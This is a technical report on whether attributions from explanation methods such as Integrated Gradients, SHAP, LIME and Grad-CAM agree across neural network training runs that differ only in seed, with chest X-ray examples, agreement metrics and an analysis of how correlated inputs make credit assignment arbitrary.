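# Stability of model explanations across training runs: raw inputs compared with higher-level features

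## What explanations are built from and what robustness means

A neural network that classifies images doesn't give reasons for its answers, so explanation methods try to supply them afterwards. Most divide the input into parts, or describe it using a set of concepts, and then score how much each part or concept contributed to the prediction. The score is called an *attribution*, and the part or concept being scored is the *unit of explanation*. A unit can be as small as one pixel or as broad as "fluid around the lungs".

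A network's weights usually start at random values, and its training data arrive in random order. A number called the *seed* fixes both. Two *training runs*, or complete trainings, that share data and architecture but not the seed tend to produce about equally accurate networks, yet the explanation of the same prediction can differ between them. A popular remedy is to build explanations from larger, more meaningful units. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, argued that explanations based on raw inputs such as pixels are often noisy and less robust, but by robust they meant stable under small changes to the input, not under retraining.

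### One X-ray, four explanations

CheXNet is a network that scores a chest X-ray for 14 findings, pneumonia among them. Suppose it gives a high pneumonia score to a film with a cloudy patch low in the right lung. (The film and its explanations are invented for illustration.)

A pixel-level explanation is a heat map that gives every pixel in the image a score. On a chest X-ray, many of the high-scoring pixels might lie on a cloudy patch, with others along a rib and a few in a corner. This level is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a part of an X-ray, but the reader has to work out what the high-scoring pixels have in common.

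For an explanation in regions, software first cuts the film into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and each patch gets one score. The patch low in the right lung scores high and the patch over the heart scores near zero. A superpixel is an *input group*, a set of raw inputs that share one score. In text, a word plays the same role. But some influences have no location. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot express the influence of the sepia tone.

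A radiologist would explain a chest film using named findings rather than pixels or patches. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) defines five of them: consolidation (dense clouding of lung tissue, typically from pneumonia or bleeding), pleural effusion (fluid in the space around the lung), pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue itself), atelectasis (partial or complete collapse of a lung) and cardiomegaly (a heart shadow at least half as wide as the chest). An explanation built from these findings could be that consolidation raised the pneumonia score a great deal, effusion raised it a little, and heart size had no effect. To produce such an explanation, someone has to connect each finding to the network's internals, for example through a *concept vector*, a direction in the internal activations that separates films with the finding from films without it. People also choose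 the list of findings in advance, so the explanation cannot include an influence that nobody listed.

*Learned features* remove the need for the list. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, which it learns during training. Those in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) include one for orthopaedic rods and screws, one for bowel obstruction, one for piercings and one for films with inverted brightness, the X-ray counterpart of the sepia problem. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks of a closely related type to interpret a single chest X-ray classifier. From 1.5 million candidate features they kept about 5,000 and predicted each diagnosis from 20 to 50 of these. The features do not have names yet; each is shown as the ten films that activate it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable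 Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of the performance of a full medical image representation with only ten features.

The *level of explanation* is how far the units are from the raw data, with pixels at the bottom and concepts at the top. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cover the whole range by writing the prediction as f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x), where h turns the input x into units and θ gives each unit its weight for that input. If h(x) = x, the units are pixels. If h adds up pixels within fixed patches, the units are regions. An expert can design h, or a network can learn it. They propose this formula for building models, but it also helps in thinking about retraining. With pixels or fixed regions, a new run can change only the weights θ. With learned features, it can also change the units, and then it is no longer obvious which features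 to compare between runs.

### Five attribution methods

Five methods recur in the experiments on retraining.

The *input gradient* is the oldest and simplest of these methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and uses its absolute value as the attribution. A large value means the score is very sensitive to small changes in that pixel.

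*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which corrects a flaw in the plain gradient. Once a score has risen and levelled off, its slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the pixel that caused the rise. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real image x. Multiplying this average by the change in the pixel gives its attribution, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline.

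*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes with each one, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders. An image has too many possible orders to compute them all, so practical versions sample or make simplifying assumptions.

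LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random subsets of an input's superpixels or words and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to samples closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds explanations from the last convolutional layer rather than from pixels. This layer is late in the network but still has the layout of an image. The method weights each feature map in the layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes.

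These methods can disagree even on one fixed function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, when x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ goes from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in the output to x₁, while the Shapley approach splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. The researchers call preferring either method "somewhat subjective". A comparison between training runs therefore has to use the same method throughout, or it will count differences between methods as differences between runs.

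### Three things "robust" can mean

Authors use "robust" and "stable" for at least three properties of an explanation.

Robustness to input changes means that a model's explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, recount a well-known definition by Ghorbani and colleagues, under which an interpretation is fragile if someone can construct an input that looks the same and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask for this kind of robustness. Near any input x₀, they want the weights θ to change by no more than a constant L times the change in the units h, or ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

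An explanation is robust to retraining if it stays similar, for the same film and explanation method, when the model is replaced with one from another training run. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, call this repeatability and reserve "reproducibility" for comparisons between different architectures. From here on, this report is about retraining and uses *run-to-run agreement* to mean how similar the explanations of one input are across runs.

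Robustness to rerunning is how little an explanation changes when the method is run again on the same input and model. The input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM evaluate fixed formulas, so they return the same map every time. LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP draw random numbers, so their explanations may change between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to its own sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook LIME's sources of uncertainty.

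An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model has the same coefficients at every input, so they are robust to input changes, but two linear models that fit the same data equally well may have quite different coefficients. Robustness to small input changes is therefore not evidence of robustness to retraining. Variation from rerunning the explanation method is a more practical problem because it affects any comparison between training runs. If LIME highlights different patches for two networks, some of the difference may come from LIME's random sampling. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, made sure that their SHAP values had converged before they compared networks, a sensible precaution with any sampled method.

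### Near-equal models

Statisticians knew about the underlying problem well before deep learning became dominant. Many different models of the same data reach about the same minimum error. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events. Breiman was concerned about interpretation, because two statisticians can fit models to the same data set that "give different pictures of nature's mechanism" (quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025).

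Formally, the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε contains every model f in a given class whose loss is within ε of the best model's loss, L(f) ≤ L* + ε. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the same thing in terms of the training procedure, which they call *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and nothing in the equations to favour one of them. This report calls the members of such a set "near-equal models". Changing the seed produces only some of them, as Apicella and colleagues point out, so a retraining experiment can miss others.

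Models with nearly the same overall performance can still disagree about individual patients. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained CheXNet 50 times from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the training X-rays. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random X-ray without it. For pneumonia, AUC averaged 0.760 on a test set of 22,433 X-rays, and about 95% of the runs fell within a band 0.023 wide. Yet one X-ray's pneumonia risk ranked at the 48th percentile in one run and at the 95th in another. Across all X-rays and findings, the average gap between highest and lowest rank was 43 percentile points. AUC is an average over thousands of X-rays, so large changes on single X-rays can cancel out.

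Models with equal accuracy do not necessarily make equal predictions. Apicella and colleagues saw the same with 100 small image classifiers per setting. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average accuracy stayed between about 86% and 87%, but for up to half of the test images at least two near-equal models gave different labels. Two networks that predict different classes for an input can hardly have the same explanation, so Apicella and colleagues compared attributions only between models that predicted the same class for the same input. The attributions still differed. On tabular data, the models shared fewer of their top-scoring features when the starting weights varied than when only the data order did. This difference was smaller on images. The number of near-equal models was a poor predictor of how much their explanations differed. On images, a looser tolerance let in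 more models but left the overlap between their explanations almost unchanged.

Two models can give the same correct answer for different reasons. Accuracy measures a model's answers at a finite set of points, while an attribution depends on how the output would change if the input changed. Two functions can have the same value at an input but slope in quite different directions there, and training rewards correct answers while putting little direct pressure on the slopes.

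Integrated Gradients has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance: two networks that give the same outputs on every input get the same attributions, even if their weights differ. So if its maps differ between two runs, the networks' outputs must differ for some images on or near the line from the black image to the film. Test sets do not normally contain half-faded X-rays, so test accuracy would not reveal this difference. Methods without this property, such as the older layer-wise relevance propagation, can give different maps even for networks with the same outputs on every input.

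### What the explanation is for

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the explanation's purpose, and Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand distinguish two purposes in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*.

One purpose of an explanation is to understand a particular model. A hospital may want to know why its installed network flagged a patient, or whether the network relies on something it shouldn't, such as a marker in the corner of the film. Suppose that the map for one training run highlights the lung and the map for another highlights the marker. If both maps have high *faithfulness*, meaning that they reflect what each model actually computes, the disagreement shows a real difference between the models, which the hospital would want to know about. This worry is realistic, since D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures that differ only in their random seed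 can produce predictors with distinct shortcuts. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations need not match across models, although they consider some robustness ideal.

The other purpose is to learn about the phenomenon in the data. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a researcher who trains a network to predict tumour growth from tissue images, then uses attributions to find out which visible features go with growth. The network is only an instrument here, and tumours do not depend on its seed, so any change in the map from seed to seed is measurement error. Faithfulness doesn't remove this error because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts it, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". Woerl and colleagues write that the variation still "does not imply that attribution results are wrong", only that they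 must at times be incomplete. For example, different runs may pick up different genuine signs of the disease.

Agreement between runs does not settle the researcher's question either. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they found suspicious. Because the ink is so useful for prediction in the training data, every run is likely to rely on it, whatever the seed. The explanations would then agree across runs, but they would point to the ink.

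Some users' needs don't fit neatly under either purpose. Ley and colleagues discuss a loan applicant whose lender retrains its model from time to time. When the applicant asks why the loan was refused, a faithful answer gives the current model's reasons. But the applicant will act on that answer over the following months and then be assessed by a retrained model, which may refuse for other reasons.

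## Measuring whether two training runs give the same explanation

To measure run-to-run agreement, a researcher trains the same architecture on the same data several times with different seeds and checks that the resulting models make the same predictions. The researcher then applies the same explanation method to each model on the same inputs, scores how similar the explanations are, and compares that score with *chance agreement*, the score that randomly shuffled attributions would get.

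### Checking that the runs are comparable

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 with nine seeds, on tasks such as recognising a speaker or the intent of a spoken command. They froze the early layers that turn the sound wave into the model's first internal representation, so every run received the same representation and attributions to it referred to the same units. With learned features, researchers have to pair up the units before comparing runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), for example, matches features one to one and accepts a pair if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7.

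The CheXNet runs showed that models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, therefore filter for both accuracy and agreement. They trained a French language model 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces and kept the 100 most accurate runs, few enough that the best and worst accuracies, a and b, did not differ significantly. They required z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/t) to be no more than 1.96, where p is the average of a and b and t is the number of test texts. They then explained only texts that all 100 models put in the same class. The accuracy filter is fairly loose. With 1,000 test texts and accuracies near 90%, it allows a gap of almost two percentage points, and a smaller test set would allow a larger gap.

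The second filter keeps only inputs for which every run makes the same prediction. This removes many of the hard cases, so the final score may not apply to them. In the speech experiment, Shen and colleagues measured agreement between predictions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement among several raters and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was at least 0.98 on the full test sets but only 0.36 to 0.68 on the inputs that at least one run got wrong.

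Measured instability depends partly on whether every run uses the same inputs. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models each had their own split into training and test data, and 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order of importance. With one fixed split, so that only the seed changed, the figure was 23%.

### Scores for comparing explanations

Shen and colleagues measure the overlap between the highest-scoring 20% of units in each run. If T₁ and T₂ are these sets for two runs, the overlap is |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁|, averaged over inputs. Suppose the chest film has 100 superpixels, so each run has 20 top superpixels, and the two runs share 10 of them. The overlap is 0.5. But two random sets of 20 would share four on average, so chance agreement is 0.2. The usual correction subtracts chance agreement and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is still 1. Here it gives (0.5 −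 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375.

Woerl and colleagues compute a signal-to-noise ratio from all the runs at once instead of comparing them in pairs. For each pixel, they take the mean attribution μ and the standard deviation σ over the runs. The ratio is ‖μ‖₂ / ‖σ‖₂, where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio below 1 means the variation between runs is larger than the average map. Pure noise scores about 0.18 with 30 runs, because the average of n unrelated maps shrinks only to about 1/√n of the size of one map.

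A high or low ratio does not show how the noise is arranged in the image, so Woerl and colleagues checked their results with structural similarity, a standard measure for comparing pictures. For two maps a and b it computes, within a small window,

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores inside the window, σₐb is the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 for identical maps. On four example images, the attribution methods ranked similarly under the two measures, except that LIME did somewhat worse on structural similarity.

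In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) pool the explanations from two runs and train a logistic regression classifier to predict which run each explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the consistency of the two runs is 1 − 2|M − 0.5|, which they average over pairs of runs. A classifier that can only guess has M = 0.5, so consistency is 1. For four small networks trained to read handwritten digits, M was between 0.973 and 0.979 for every pair. An accuracy of 0.975 gives a consistency of 1 − 2 × 0.475 = 0.05.

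Watson and colleagues first tried standard tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The p-values were too small for the computer to represent, which showed that the explanations differed but not by how much. The classifier gives a usable score, but unlike the other scores, it doesn't compare the two runs' explanations of the same film. Shuffling one run's explanations among the films would hardly change M, although the films and explanations would no longer match. A tiny but constant offset in one pixel, meanwhile, could make two runs perfectly separable even if every pair of maps looked identical to a radiologist. Watson and colleagues also use the classifier's training accuracy, averaged over ten-fold cross-validation. Accuracy on held-out explanations is a safer choice, because a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly when there are more pixels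 than explanations.

Sign agreement is the share of units whose attributions have the same sign in both runs, (1/d) Σᵢ 1[sign(aᵢ) = sign(bᵢ)] for d units. A patch may raise the pneumonia score in one run and lower it in another, and a map of absolute values would hide the difference. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports that after a network's top layers were replaced with random weights, its Integrated Gradients maps still looked much like the originals, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero. Chance agreement is 0.5 only if positive and negative scores are equally common. If 80% of the scores are positive in each run, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Scores close to zero change sign easily, so it makes sense to count only units with large attributions.

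### Choosing between scores

Bogaert and colleagues looked for cases in which a stability measure goes wrong, and a small example of the same kind shows what they found. Suppose one run gives three words the scores 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 0, 1 and 2. If the runs swap their scores for the middle word, they become 2, 1, 4 and 0, 3, 2. The average explanation is 1, 2, 3 in both cases, and each word's scores still differ by 2, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. But the correlation between the runs has dropped from 1 to −0.14, and they no longer agree on the top word.

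Correlation has the opposite weakness. In the first case it was a perfect 1, even though every word's score differed by 2 between the runs and one run gave the first word no credit. Bogaert and colleagues recommend correlation for comparing many settings, and box plots of each word's scores for examining single texts. The plots can show one very unstable word that an average would hide among several stable ones.

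Bogaert and colleagues correlate each run with the average explanation instead of with every other run, which takes less computation but gives higher correlations. If signal and noise contribute equally to the variance of the scores, two runs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the average over many runs. Including a run in the average would inflate its correlation, so they compute the average from 90% of the runs and compare it with the remaining 10%.

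### Why scores from different levels are hard to compare

The top 20% of a five-word sentence is one word, so the overlap between two runs is either 0 or 1, and a slight change in the scores of two nearly tied words can switch it from one to the other. In a 50,000-pixel image, the top 20% is 10,000 pixels, so the same slight change would move the overlap by one part in 10,000. Correcting for chance gives chance-level agreement and perfect agreement the same values for both inputs, but the values in between are still not comparable.

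The classifier test gives higher consistency scores to explanations with fewer units, even when each unit is equally stable. Suppose that the average score of every unit differs between two runs by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that the units vary independently and follow normal distributions. With five words, the best possible classifier is right about 54% of the time, so consistency is 0.91. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image, the classifier can combine 784 small differences and be right 92% of the time, so consistency is 0.16.

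Maps with only positive values have an advantage on the signal-to-noise ratio. For maps of pure noise drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio approaches zero over many runs. If a researcher takes absolute values first, it rises to about 1.3, because positive values cannot cancel out when averaged. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so its ratio needs to be compared with a baseline that also has only positive values.

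Smoothing can raise agreement too. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that averaging gradients within fixed superpixels never increases the distance between a trained network's map and the ideal map that unlimited training data would give. The same proof applies to the maps of any two networks, and even to two maps of random numbers, so a shorter distance after averaging is weak evidence that the networks agree. A fairer test applies the same averaging to the baseline maps.

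Shuffled attributions can also be too easy a baseline. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods have built-in biases towards certain words and positions, which can make runs agree whatever the text. A stricter baseline would compare one run's explanation of a film with another run's explanation of a different film, since this would preserve those biases. In an extreme case from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the maps produced by Guided Backpropagation did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Such a method could show excellent agreement between runs while revealing almost nothing about what the network had learned.

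### Separating training noise from explainer noise

The random sampling in LIME and SHAP adds explainer noise to any comparison between runs. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) measures this noise by repeating an explanation M times with different explainer seeds and averaging the similarity to the original, (1/M) Σₘ sim(u, uᵐ). This average is a useful ceiling for the similarity to expect between runs. If two SHAP explanations of the same network overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between networks is weak evidence that retraining changed the explanation.

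Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed in separate sets of comparisons. They used four tabular datasets on credit, income and diabetes, and five types of model. SHAP filled in the features it hid with values from a background sample of 100 training rows. For the fixed-model test, they drew five different samples, which gave ten pairs of explanations for each person.

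With a neural network for tabular data, the top three features changed in 24% to 30% of the comparisons on three of the data sets and in 49% on the fourth, Give Me Some Credit. On that data set, even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons. The top features could change even when the prediction was confident. The network predicted a 94% probability that one loan applicant was a bad risk, yet the top three features changed in all ten comparisons.

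Hwang and colleagues stress that the Euclidean distance between the same explanations almost never exceeded its random baseline. The contrast with rankings comes partly from the baselines. The distance baseline assumes that two explanations divide up their attribution independently, so it already allows for a lot of disagreement. The ranking baseline assumes two scrambled copies of a shared ranking, and it was so low that any change in the top three exceeded it.

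More computation removes much of this noise. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut changes in the top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced them to about zero. A shortcut that replaces the rows with cluster centres also made reruns agree with each other, but for a decision tree, 89% of its top threes differed from those computed with the full training data, compared with 6% for random rows.

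Changing the model's seed generally mattered more than changing the explainer's seed on the two small data sets and less on the two large ones, although the design did not isolate all of SHAP's internal sampling. A researcher can reduce the explainer's noise by explaining each network r times and averaging the results. The variance between the averages is then the training variance plus 1/r of the explainer variance, which can be estimated from the spread among the reruns.

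In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) estimate how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They run each method 50 times per input and find the longest list of top features whose score distributions are all clearly separated. SHAP was nearly deterministic on two of their four data sets, which they attribute to a large sample size. This is consistent with the effect of sample size in Hwang and colleagues' results.

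### How many runs are needed

Five runs give 10 pairs, nine give 36 and 30 give 435, but the pairs are not independent. With nine runs, a single unusual run affects eight of the 36 pairs, so the amount of evidence depends on the number of runs rather than the number of pairs.

Bogaert and colleagues give a confidence interval for the average correlation. They transform each run's correlation ρ with F = arctanh(ρ), which makes the values roughly normally distributed, take the mean F̄ and standard deviation s over m runs, and convert F̄ ± 2s/√m back with tanh. If the average correlation is 0.7 and s is 0.3, five runs give an interval from 0.54 to 0.81, 30 runs give 0.64 to 0.75, and 100 runs give 0.67 to 0.73. Explaining more inputs does not make up for having few runs, because all the explanations still come from the same few networks.

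Five runs are enough to detect severe disagreement but not to rank two methods with similar scores. About 30 runs, the number Woerl and colleagues used, is more reasonable for ranking such methods or producing a reliable average map. More runs also make it easier to detect rare behaviour. If one run in ten relies on a marker in the corner of the film, the chance of seeing no such run is 59% with five runs and 4% with 30.

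## Why redundant inputs make explanations vary between training runs

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are nearly always equal, and must predict twice their shared value. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can do this with weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). When both inputs are 3, all three versions predict 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by its input, so the attributions are (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3). The attributions always total 6, but how that total is split between the two inputs is arbitrary. Individual scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 6, because weights of (11, −9) fit just as well and give attributions of (33, −27).

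With ordinary gradient descent, the starting weights determine how the total weight is divided between the two inputs. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. Equal inputs therefore move both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.5) ends at (1.4, 0.6), and a run that starts at (−0.2, 0.6) ends at (0.6, 1.4), so the seed determines which input looks more important. The order of the data makes no difference in this example, which fits Apicella and colleagues' finding that starting weights change attributions on tabular data more than data order does. A penalty on the sum of squared weights would make every run divide the weight equally, because two weights with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal.

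Real inputs are rarely exact copies. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the target is x₁ + x₂. With weights (2, 0), the error is x₁ − x₂, which has variance 2(1 − ρ), while the target has variance 2(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.98 the error variance is about 1% of the target's, so a model loses very little accuracy by ignoring one input. Training is also slow to even out the two weights. The difference w₁ − w₂ approaches its best value more slowly than the sum w₁ + w₂ does, by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 99 at ρ = 0.98. When the sum has closed 99% of its gap, the difference has closed less than 5%, so a run that stops there keeps most of its starting difference.

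### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting also splits importance arbitrarily between correlated features, but for a different reason. It builds a model from many small decision trees, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the first of several correlated features to enter a tree gains an advantage that grows from tree to tree, because that tree uses up part of the signal the features share and leaves errors that slightly favour the feature already chosen.

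To test this, they took a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 and measured how much of the group's SHAP importance went to its top feature. The share grew with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the explanations. They also point to a very large model of about 15,000 trees, whose feature rankings were the least reproducible at every correlation they tried. This is weaker evidence because the large model predicted worse than the others, and its rankings were already less reproducible when the features were uncorrelated, so first-mover bias can't be the whole explanation.

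Other kinds of model divide credit among correlated features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* notes that the lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weights to zero, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest. A random forest trains each tree independently, so the importance of interchangeable features evens out as the number of trees grows.

### Neighbouring pixels

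Neighbouring pixels in a photograph or an X-ray usually have similar brightness, so they behave much like x₁ and x₂. If two of them were always equal, a network could become more sensitive to one and less sensitive to the other without changing any prediction. The same is true of larger combinations of pixels. If the images in the data do not vary along a direction v, then v·(x − x̄) = 0 for every image x, where x̄ is the average image. The function f′(x) = f(x) + v·(x − x̄) therefore makes the same predictions as f on all of these images, but its input gradient differs by v everywhere.

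*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) describes how, when data fill far fewer dimensions than the input has, two models can have perpendicular decision boundaries and still be equivalent in the dimensions that matter. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), the number of models with mutually perpendicular gradients grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but many of these models differ only in directions that lead away from natural images.

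Even a moderate off-data component can dominate a comparison of gradient maps. Suppose two runs have the same gradient along the data, but each also has an off-data component that is s times as long and unrelated to the other run's. The cosine similarity of the full gradients is then 1/(1 + s²). It is 0.5 when the off-data component is as long as the shared one and 0.2 when it is twice as long, even though the two networks treat every realistic image identically.

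*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) splits image attributions into a component along the data and a component perpendicular to it. Only the component along the data had visible structure. Retraining with another seed only slightly changed the fraction of the gradient that lay along the data. This is consistent with every run having an off-data component of similar size, but it doesn't show whether that component changes direction between runs.

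Redundant inputs allow the gradient to vary between training runs, and the training procedure determines how much it does. A linear model that starts from zero weights never gains a weight component outside the span of the training images, because each training step adds or subtracts a multiple of a training image. Support vector machines can give stable explanations even at the pixel level, because their training problem normally has a single solution. In neural networks, the amount of variation also depends on depth and width.

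### When adding up scores helps

If credit moves around within a group of inputs, the group's total should be steadier than the scores of its members. Suppose that each of m units has an average attribution of s over many runs, that its score in a single run deviates from s with a standard deviation of σ, and that the deviations of any two units have a correlation of r. The sum of the scores has an average of ms. Its variance is mσ² from the units themselves plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs. The signal-to-noise ratio of the sum is therefore

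ms / (σ√(m(1 + (m − 1)r))) = (s/σ) × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r)).

The ratio for a single unit is s/σ, so the square root is the gain from grouping.

| Correlation r | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With 100 pixels and uncorrelated deviations, grouping improves the ratio as much as averaging 100 training runs would. If the deviations have a correlation of r = 0.5, grouping helps no more than averaging two runs, and enlarging the group adds little because the gain cannot exceed 1/√r. Positive correlations are likely when the importance of a whole region varies between runs. For example, if one network relies on the lung and another on a marker in the corner, all the lung pixels gain or lose importance together.

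Redundancy pushes the correlation between inputs' attributions below zero. In the two-input example, x₂ loses whatever attribution x₁ gains, so r = −1 and the variance of their total is zero. For m units with a fixed total, the correlation between any two is −1/(m − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 units. With 100 units, a correlation of exactly −0.01 would give a gain of 100, while +0.01 gives 7. A correlation too small to notice between two pixels can therefore greatly change how much grouping helps. SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, but this does not fix a group's total. *The Attribution Impossibility* points out that models differ both in their predictions and in how much of a prediction they draw from the group.

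The formula assumes that all m signals are equal and do not cancel. This fails when a network responds to an edge with positive scores on one side and negative scores on the other. If 60 pixels have a signal of s and 40 have a signal of −s, the sum is only 20s. With unrelated deviations, the gain drops from 10 to 2, and at r = 0.5 the sum is less reliable than a single pixel. Grouping also reduces reliability if only one pixel in 100 matters, because the other 99 add noise but no signal. The result also depends on whether a user takes absolute values before or after adding. The weights (2, 0) and (11, −9) both sum to 2, but their absolute values sum to 2 and 20.

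### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

The main theorem of *The Attribution Impossibility* is that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Overall importance can be measured, for example, by a feature's average absolute SHAP value across a data set. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attributions do. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features.

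The proof assumes only that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher, as the models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) do. Suppose model f scores feature j higher than feature k, and model f′ scores k higher than j. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same contradiction arises with f.

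Correlation matters to the theorem only through its premise, which correlated features don't always satisfy. In a set of about 32,600 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none changed order notably because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. In breast-cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in only 2% of seeds. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, changed order in 48%. The theorem doesn't predict these rates, since it holds even if the order reverses in only one run in a million.

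The researchers checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The core result needs no assumption besides the premise. Writing the theory in Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of its axioms, which the researchers then fixed.

The numerical results depend on more assumptions. For boosted trees, the theory predicts that the dominant feature in a group is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as each of the others, or 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. This ratio requires nine axioms but follows mainly from two. The first is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The second is that, with T trees, the first feature chosen gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). The results on how averaging over models converges, and on how many models a user needs to query, use all 16 axioms.

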